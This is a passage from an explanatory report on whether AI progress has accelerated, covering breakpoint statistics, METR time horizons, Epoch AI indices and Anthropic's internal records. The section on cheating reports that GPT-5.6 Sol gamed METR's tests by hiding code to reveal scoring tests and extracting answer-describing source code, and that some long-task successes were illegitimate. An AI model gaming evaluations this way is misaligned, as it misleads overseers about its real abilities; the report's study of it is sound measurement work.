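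Each round also searched for the breakpoint again. It fell on 11 December 2025 in 48% of rounds, on the release date of GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and on nearby release dates in most of the rest. If Jaffe and Sherburn had treated the date as known and kept it fixed, the interval for the later doubling time would have been 2.3 to 4.8 months, about a quarter narrower.

A bootstrap must also account for the correlation between attempts at the same task. Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR gave an AI several attempts at the same task, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures. Their baseline model predicts about 60% if attempts are independent. Ten attempts at one task therefore contain much less information than single attempts at ten tasks, and a bootstrap that resampled only individual attempts would produce intervals that are too narrow. METR, like Jaffe and Sherburn,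 avoids this by resampling tasks as well as attempts, and METR also resamples families of related tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn still found a break in TasteVal when they varied their method. The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when they compared every AI directly with the experts, forced the two lines to meet, or dropped the two newest models. Without the two newest models, 82% of rounds showed a break by the ordinary 5% threshold for F, compared with at least 91% in the other variants. But only six of the models came out before GPT-5.2, so the early trend is estimated from few points. The residuals around the single line were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, a pattern that a smooth upward bend would also produce.

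A second measure from the same runs showed no significant break. The performance multiplier compares an AI's final score with the expert's, regardless of how quickly the AI reached it, and it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Its largest F statistic was 7.2, also on 11 December 2025. That would look like strong evidence of a break if the date had been chosen in advance (p of about 0.008), but Jaffe and Sherburn obtained a p-value of 0.12 after allowing for the search for a break date.

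The two measures can diverge because late improvements take a lot of computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 had a performance multiplier of 1.14, barely above the 1.11 of Claude Opus 5.0, but its compute multiplier was 2.30, compared with 1.29. The compute multiplier is arguably more relevant to forecasts of how fast AI could speed up research, because it measures savings in compute, which is scarce. But it covers only part of that research, on problems that someone else chose and that a program can score quickly. TasteVal is therefore strong evidence that one measure of research skill grew faster, but weaker evidence that research itself sped up by a similar factor.

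General progress does not seem to explain the break either. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against the ECI instead of time, the trend broke at the same model. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. If the benchmark had followed general capability at a fixed rate, the plot would have been a straight line.

### Penalties for complexity and predictions of later data

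The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares curves by adding a penalty for each parameter. For errors that are roughly normal, it is:

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln n

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares curves using their sum of squared residuals and number of parameters, and the curve with the lower BIC is preferred. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses it to choose between a single line and one with a breakpoint. A single line has two parameters, while two separate lines and their breakpoint have five, so with 17 models the extra penalty is 3 × ln 17, or 8.5. The second line has to cut the squared error by about 40% to offset this penalty.

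By this standard, even TasteVal's performance multiplier would have a break, because an F of 7.2 with 17 models corresponds to a cut of just over half in the residual sum of squares. The test that allowed for the search gave weaker evidence of a break. The two differ partly because this form of the BIC counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, even though two lines have many more chances to fit noise when the break can fall at any of a dozen releases. In short series, a better BIC for two lines is a reason to look more closely, but not a substitute for a test that repeats the search.

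Comparisons that do not penalise extra parameters are weaker still. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with S-shaped curves, which imply that AI capabilities will level off in the near future, and reports a smaller error than METR's exponential. As the paper acknowledges, this comparison is not rigorous, because its model has more parameters. Testing both curves against later data is a better way to choose between them, and so far those data have not favoured a plateau. The version of METR's chart that Nguyen and Fithian reproduced, which runs to Claude Mythos in May 2026, still shows an exponential increase.

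An analyst can imitate this kind of check by holding back later data. Epoch AI fits each curve to the models released up to a certain date, predicts the results of later ones, then adds the next model to the fitting data and repeats. The score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and result. Epoch AI chose predictions up to six months ahead as its main measure before comparing eight curves this way. Extra parameters improve the score only if they capture a pattern that persists, because a curve that bends to fit noise will usually predict badly.

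The ranking of curves can still depend on a single AI model, so Epoch AI removed one model at a time. It kept a curve on its list of best curves if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. It describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test.

Testing predictions is a slow way to confirm a recent break. Earlier data give no sign that a break is coming, so a curve with a breakpoint has no advantage until the fitting data include several models from after the break. The starting date can also bias the result. Ho and colleagues extended the ECI-style trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models. But they deliberately chose a date just before reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Their result shows that a simple forecast would have failed at that point,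 but it doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

### How quickly a doubling of pace would show

Ho and colleagues also examined how soon their capability index could detect a sudden speed-up. They used synthetic data, so they knew the true date and size of the break. In a typical setup, they spread 600 simulated models over 2020 to 2030. The models' abilities rose linearly until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards, with some random noise. The difficulty of 30 simulated benchmarks rose at the pre-2027 rate throughout. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%, because a test that is far too easy or too hard reveals little about ability.

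They estimated each model's capability from these scores alone, as they would with real data. They then fitted a line with one breakpoint, mainly to the frontier series, and estimated the breakpoint's date as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, they detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Detection took longer if only a quarter of the models sped up. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Surprisingly, they could detect a fourfold or eightfold increase in pace only slightly sooner than a doubling.

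This speed came with a high rate of false alarms. In synthetic data with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. A high rate is to be expected because the method searches for the best breakpoint and then uses only the slope ratio, without checking how uncertain that ratio is. If the second segment contains only a few models, it can have almost any slope.

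An alarm from such a method should therefore only moderately change a forecaster's estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the method would detect every real doubling. An alarm would raise that chance to about 40%, or to 64% if the false alarm rate were 14%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, and suggest that established techniques for monitoring data as they arrive could make it more reliable.

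On real data from 2023 onward, the method placed a breakpoint in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.95. That is just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues set, so by their own rule they did not detect an acceleration. Missing the threshold should not count for much, since the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either slope. Including the sparser results from before 2023 gave a ratio of about 1.7 and a breakpoint in mid-2024.

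METR's time horizons provide better support, as their faster growth since 2024 implies a ratio of about 1.75. The two measures use different tests, so a flaw in one benchmark is less likely to explain the change. But they cover many of the same models, so an unusually strong or weak release could affect both. The method also assumes a single breakpoint, and Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations may be more gradual. The evidence for faster growth after early 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sudden change in April.

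### Why slowdowns take longer to show

Speed-ups are easier to detect than slowdowns of the same proportion. If the time horizon has been doubling every six months and the growth rate doubles, the new trend is one doubling above the old one after six months. If the growth rate halves, the new trend takes a year to fall one doubling below the old one. METR's error on a single model is about one doubling, so the slowdown would be hard to distinguish from noise for roughly twice as long.

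The frontier series makes the difference larger because it leaves out every model that fails to set a record. An exceptionally strong release appears above the trend as soon as its results come out and can make the latest slope look much steeper, while a disappointing release adds no point to the series. If progress stopped completely, the series would end at the last record, and a line fitted to it would keep the same slope indefinitely.

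A slowdown therefore first appears as a longer wait for the next record. In Epoch AI's list of ECI scores, models set twelve records between the end of February 2024 and mid-November 2025, or about one every two months. If records arrived at random at that rate, a gap of at least six months would follow any given record about 5% of the time. Six months without a record would be a reasonable warning sign, though companies could also be holding models back or all working on longer projects. An analyst who searched the whole series for its longest gap would need to find one longer than six months for it to be an equally strong sign.

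The same list contains a much longer gap. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 almost a year later. The gap could have looked like a stall at the end of 2023, but it could also have occurred while other developers improved at a normal pace, if GPT-4 was unusually advanced for its time or its estimated score is too high (the 95% interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7).

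An early record that is too high can later exaggerate a speed-up, because it flattens the slope that follows and growth then appears to accelerate when ordinary progress passes the record. Frontier series are therefore most biased toward speed-ups at their latest point, where a lucky score has just raised the trend. Earlier in the series, a lucky score can produce a false slowdown followed by a false recovery.

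Epoch AI checks for some of these problems by preparing the data in several ways. One version includes all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, so weak models can pull the trend down. Another records the best available score on each day, so a wait between records appears as a flat stretch that affects the fitted line. However, this creates hundreds of points from a few models, and a test that treated them as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. A third version draws straight lines between successive records, so that a period with many releases does not look faster merely because it has more points. This version cannot reveal a current slowdown, because the line stops at the last record until a new one is set.

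## Public measurements: from seven months per doubling to about four

METR's time horizons are the best-known public evidence that AI progress has sped up. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and it now estimates a little over four months for models released since 2023. Better models explain only part of the difference, because METR also changed its tasks. The strongest models can now do nearly all of these tasks, so the most recent estimates are hard to interpret. Other benchmarks help show whether the speed-up is real and how widely it applies.

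### The first estimate

Kwa, West and colleagues published the seven-month figure in March 2025, in the first version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It reported results for 13 frontier models released since 2019. The oldest models could do almost nothing that takes a person more than a minute, so METR wrote 66 very short tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Without these tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was still within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

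They also suggested that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later results, this suggestion was first based on six data points. Six models, each measured with a large error, were too few to show whether the trend had accelerated.

### New tasks and new models

In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks in place of the original 170. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and corrected 53, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 models and compared the doubling times:

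| Models included | Old tasks (95% interval) | New tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| 2023 onward | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onward | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. It joined their old results to the new ones, so the first row is weaker evidence than it seems that the new tasks made no difference.

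Growth since 2024 was 1.80 times the rate for the full series on the old tasks alone, and 2.22 times on the new tasks. Measured on a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the apparent speed-up since 2024 was therefore present before METR changed its tasks. But for models since 2023, the ratio rose from 1.18 to 1.50, so the new tasks account for more than half of the speed-up. These shares are approximate, because the old and new columns include slightly different sets of models.

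The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of earlier models and raising those of later ones. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for o3 and GPT-5 rose by 29% and 55%. METR had also changed its testing software, but this had little effect. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR concluded that the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the earlier ones, so the two versions of the task set measure slightly different things.

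There are good reasons to prefer the new version. Its additional long tasks lowered the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 also now excludes the long-run estimate of 196 days, which it included on the old tasks. METR gave no interval for the doubling time since 2024, which is the shortest of the three estimates and is based on the fewest models.

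METR had people complete only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new version and estimated how long the others would take. If those estimates were too high, recent horizons would be too long and growth would look too fast. Suppose the error had doubled the newest models' horizons and left older ones unchanged. At 88.6 days per doubling, two years contain 8.2 doublings. Removing one would lengthen the doubling time to about 101 days, which would weaken the speed-up but not remove it.

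### What "about four months" refers to

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation of its fits. Regularisation is a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, and it has most influence where data are scarce, as they are for models that fail few tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data as of October 2026, shows that the correction lowered the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 5.3 hours in January, is now 4.9.

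The doubling time for the period since 2023 is now about 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), almost unchanged from 131 days in January. Strong new models seem to have offset the effect of the correction.

People who say the horizon doubles every four months are usually citing this figure, which is about 4.2 months and covers models since 2023. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was under three months. Rounding the doubling times to seven and four months exaggerates the change, since it gives a slope ratio of 1.75, while the unrounded times of 196.5 and 129 days give 1.52.

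*METR Time Horizons*, another summary, describes growth rising from roughly threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, which implies a recent doubling time of 110 days. METR's doubling times of 129 and 88.6 days correspond to sevenfold and seventeenfold growth a year, respectively. The commentary predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

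### Few long tasks and wide intervals

Metavert lists these horizons for recent models, after the March correction:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
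| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, says this result did much to create the impression of a new acceleration. But Lee also notes that the result was very uncertain, and thinks the apparent acceleration may have been a statistical artefact. METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

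The 80% horizons support Lee's caution. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was only 6% ahead of GPT-5.2, and behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, which are more numerous, so it should be less sensitive to a few results on the longest tasks. The later jump to Claude Mythos Preview is more convincing because it appears on both measures. Its 80% horizon was about twice that of the next best model.

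Even so, the new record is weak evidence of the current growth rate. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon doubled 1.8 times in about four and a half months, or once every two and a half months. If the true horizon of Claude Mythos Preview were 8.5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be nearly six months. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the task set as nearly saturated.

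A test that is too easy normally creates a false slowdown, because models that solve every task get the same score, however capable they are. METR's method instead extends a fitted curve beyond the range of its tasks, so its estimates can be too high or too low.

### Cheating and the November update

In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different horizons. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the scoring tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software, though it noted that the software's prompts can affect the rate.

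According to Metavert, the 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three figures reliable. The gap between the lowest and highest is 4.6 doublings, or about 19 months of progress at 129 days per doubling.

Whether the model looks like a slowdown or a speed-up depends on how cheating is counted. If the horizon had doubled every 129 days starting from Claude Opus 4.5, it would have reached about 15 hours by late June. The lowest value is below that trend, and the other two are far above it. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model completed the task as intended, but it probably understates ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved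 cheating avoids this problem, but if a model cheats mainly when a task is hard, the remaining tasks are too easy to be representative.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem. Metavert reports that METR reviewed apparently successful attempts at tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. If newer models cheat more often, or attempt more tasks where cheating helps, undetected cheating would inflate recent horizons more than old ones and exaggerate a speed-up.

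According to Newsroom America, METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, shows some capabilities still improving exponentially. This gives no sign of a general plateau, but exponential growth alone doesn't show whether the growth rate has changed.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5;
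- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from Time Horizon 1.1;
- a mathematics index, which combines results on individual questions from several competitions and benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

The study fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score (or the logarithm of the horizon) and t is the time in years since the first observation. The other letters are fitted parameters.

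| Curve | Form | Growth implied |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Piecewise line | A single line or one with a breakpoint, whichever has the lower BIC | Constant rate or one change |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
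| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rapid acceleration |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

For the time horizon, y is already a logarithm, so the exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted the results of later models. The forecasts started from results up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2.

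Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line: the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning split fit these three best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. This combines a level shift with a slope change, which helps explain why estimates of the slope ratio vary so much.

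The result held for all four ways Epoch AI prepared the data. The shape of the trend is still uncertain, however, because several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure.

Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning model" is an imprecise category. Around the time these models appeared, developers began using much more computation when models answer questions and much more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and the study cannot separate these causes. The reasoning split also has an advantage over the other curves because the analysts knew which models to put on each line.

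Epoch AI tested more kinds of acceleration than of slowdown. Five of the eight curves can only bend upward, and none levels off, though the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown slower growth. This selection alone does not explain the result, because the upward-bending curves still had to predict new models better than a straight line did.

### The exception, WeirdML V2

A single line fit the WeirdML V2 results best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's unusual conditions may be responsible. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, which is not how developers have been training them to work. The series also includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break might not show.

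*WeirdML time horizons* converts results on the WeirdML benchmark into human working time and finds fast growth at a constant rate, with the horizon doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for a GPT-4 model of June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the constant rate is right, progress on WeirdML was already close to METR's recent pace before reasoning models appeared. The conversion is less reliable than METR's, because language models estimated how long people would need and nobody timed people doing the tasks.

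### The capabilities index since 2024

The capabilities index shows one clear speed-up, in 2024, and little change in pace since. Ho and colleagues placed the breakpoint in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later estimated that the best score rose about 15 points a year after that month, roughly 90% faster than before.

Epoch AI's latest figure is 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about AI research at OpenAI. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so a 20-point gain would take about 17 months at this rate. The difference between 14 and 15 points a year is too small to count as a slowdown, especially as the two estimates cover different periods.

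The same article gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. That would be a slope ratio of about 1.17 relative to Epoch AI's rate, well below the usual thresholds for a break. The two versions may differ in the models and tests they include. The clearest sign of a second acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which included unreleased models.

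If the relation Ho and colleagues found between the index and the time horizon still holds, a steady rise in the index corresponds to a constant doubling time for the horizon. The public evidence supports a constant doubling time better than one that has kept shrinking since 2024.

### Other domains and cyber tasks

METR's time horizon mostly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which converted results on nine other benchmarks into time horizons to see whether other skills followed a similar path. Horizons for scientific questions, competition mathematics and programming were doubling every two to six months. Those for visual computer use were far shorter but growing at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving cars grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

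So METR's tasks were not the only ones with a doubling time of about four months. But the comparison is weaker evidence that growth had sped up, because most of these benchmarks cover too short a period to give a reliable earlier rate. The estimates of how long tasks take humans were also rougher than in METR's main study. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so even where doubling times are similar, AI may reach a given horizon in some domains years before it does in others.

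The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete doubled every eight months. It later shortened this to 4.7 months, and newer models then did better than either trend predicted, as it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The two doubling times imply a slope ratio of 1.7, close to the estimates for software. But part of the revision may correct an early estimate that was too slow, and results above a trend can come from a level shift as easily as from a steeper slope.

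Cyber tasks also resemble programming and mathematics in that a program can check whether an answer is right, which makes all three well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models still fall short on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move toward such tests.

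So far, evidence from more realistic software work shows differences in the level of AI performance more clearly than differences in its growth rate. In the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR's *Notes* include a later finding that project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. If that share stayed constant, the benchmark would overstate what AI can do without distorting the growth rate. The benchmark would also exaggerate the speed-up if newer models were better at passing tests but no better at writing acceptable code.

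### The case for a plateau

A different reading of METR's data is that growth is about to level off. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's method, γ is the ceiling, and the two δ parameters set the speed and timing of the rise. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling. The fit put that point at 6 June 2025, several months before the newest model in the data.

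That date implies a ceiling of only around 200 minutes. The models released just before and after that date were o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, with 109, so the horizon would have been about 100 minutes when the curve reached half its height.

The fit looks impressive partly because it minimises squared errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons the most weight, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Missing the 173-minute horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% adds about ten times as much squared error as missing GPT-4's horizon by its full 5.4 minutes. A curve can therefore follow the last few models closely and still describe growth over the whole period poorly. METR also objects that when only the early part of an S-curve is visible, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

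Later models have not stayed below this ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit, and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks. Its interval included 200 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the forecast. Later results use the new tasks, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over five hours. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, at 5.7 to 6.4 hours, would be roughly compatible with a plateau at that level, but Claude Mythos Preview would not, since the bottom of its interval is 8.5 hours.

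The paper's more interesting argument is a second model, in which the horizon is a product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes mostly from a model's size and initial training data, and reasoning ability from later training. Each follows its own S-curve, so reasoning can raise the horizon after base ability has begun to level off. The reasoning term is zero for models without the later training. The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

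When the effects of several technologies multiply, their growth rates add. Each technology contributes its full growth rate at first and almost nothing once it nears its ceiling. A fixed set of technologies therefore produces a series of slowdowns, and only a new technology can speed growth up again. On this view, the exponential trend since 2019 came from a series of breakthroughs, each arriving in time to replace the last, and would end if the breakthroughs stopped. This is a plausible account of 2024, but it makes the forecast depend on whether another breakthrough comes, which METR's data cannot show in advance.

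This second model predicts about the same growth as METR's original exponential until early July 2026, and a plateau soon afterwards. Its predictions were already too low by then. At the old rate, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes would have grown to about six hours by July, or nine to ten hours after the largest adjustment for the new tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours in April, although the lower end of its interval is 8.5 hours.

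The predicted levelling-off is harder to check. METR's next measurement was of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon could be anywhere from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating is counted. The exponential improvement in METR's November update is evidence against a plateau, but the update came less than five months after the two forecasts were supposed to diverge.

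## Records from inside AI companies

Outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use, often months after staff have started using them. The companies score unreleased models, track their own staff and computing power, and log how researchers use AI. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each made some of these records public. Anthropic's records contain the strongest evidence of a second speed-up, after the one in 2024. Data on everyday research at OpenAI and Google suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks, and is improving more slowly, than benchmarks imply.

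### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card, the technical document released with the model, Anthropic reported a score far above its earlier trend on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to hugobowne's notes on the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link these benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

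Anthropic looked for a speed-up by calculating slope ratios, and the answer depended heavily on which model it chose as the breakpoint:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows. With the later breakpoint, the second slope depends on two models announced 61 days apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the ratio would have been about 2.9, so the ratio of 4.28 is poor evidence of a lasting growth rate.

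Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, made a level shift look more likely. Anthropic fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that slope. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, or about one month, which is within the margin of error.

Model size could explain the difference. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as an Opus model, which suggests that it was much larger. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to public benchmarks, five times as much training compute adds about 0.27 units of capability, or six months of progress at the average rate they estimated. This is close to the size of the jump, although price is only a rough guide to training compute. If size was the whole explanation, Anthropic would have gained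 several months of progress once and then returned to its old pace, because it could not make its models five times larger every few months.

Others saw the start of a faster trend, in which Mythos Preview would help Anthropic build its successors sooner. Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence against this, because it came out too soon to have benefited much from such help. Anthropic credited the jump to its human researchers, without giving details, so the jump was not evidence of a research feedback loop either.

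Only data from later models could show whether the index had made a one-time jump or its slope had changed. Suppose the index had been rising 15 points a year, then gained 6 points at once and went back to its old rate. Average growth, including the jump, would be 1.8 times the old rate after six months, 1.4 times after a year and 1.2 times after two. If the slope had increased instead, the ratio would stay high.

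### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

METR had access to such later models during its assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the material it received, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR also held about 15 interviews, and two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up worked closely with it. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's own scores.

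The main estimate uses the same kind of calculation as the Mythos Preview card, with the breakpoint in October 2025, and gives the slope ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR described this as one year of benchmark progress that matched the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

Brinsa explains that METR could place models the company never released on the same timeline as released ones by using the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees. The choice of date can affect the slope of the trend. If a company waited one month to release a model at the start of a year and four months at the end, twelve months of internal progress would be spread over fifteen months of public releases, and progress would look 20% slower to outsiders than to staff.

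The Indian Express reports that the assessment covered three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022. Including the newest models raised the slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9, whereas a single level shift at Mythos Preview should have lowered it. This is the best public evidence that the change of 2026 was more than a one-off jump. But the new models finished training within about four months of one another, so they may all have benefited from one advance, and the last points in a series strongly influence its slope.

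The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of models and the assumptions behind the index matter more, but the interval leaves them out. Brinsa reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

This assumption matters because the distance between two levels of ability on an index has to be inferred from task results. Solving a few more of the hardest tasks implies a large gain if those tasks are far apart in difficulty, and a small gain if they are close together. Stretching the whole scale evenly would leave the slope ratio unchanged, but stretching only the top would raise it, because the newest models are there. At the low end of METR's range, there was hardly any acceleration.

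METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and it therefore gave a wider range (1.3 to 3) than the interval. Most but not all of the staff who worked on the assessment agreed with this judgement. They also relied on evidence that they could not publish. METR had previously thought a clear acceleration unlikely. It reasoned that research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal to produce one. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

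### Compute, staff and AI as causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute for each generation of models, but it had also done so before October 2025, so the earlier slope already reflects steady growth in compute. Compute could make the later slope steeper only if its growth rate increased.

That increase would have had to be very large. In Ho and colleagues' equation, capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, with about 0.3 from better algorithms and 0.25 from compute. Multiplying the total by 1.9 gives about 1.05 units. If algorithms had kept improving at their old pace, compute would have had to contribute about 0.75, three times as much as before. That would require compute to grow roughly eightyfold a year instead of roughly fourfold. These figures describe the whole field, not Anthropic, but they show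 why METR could rule out this explanation more confidently than it could measure the acceleration. Growth that large would be obvious in the compute records METR had.

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster-growing inputs, including spending, could account for much of the speed-up, but do not settle how large AI's share was. Their analysis could be right even if METR is right to rule out training compute, because a company can also spend more on researchers, data and small experiments. But it competes with the view that AI was the main cause.

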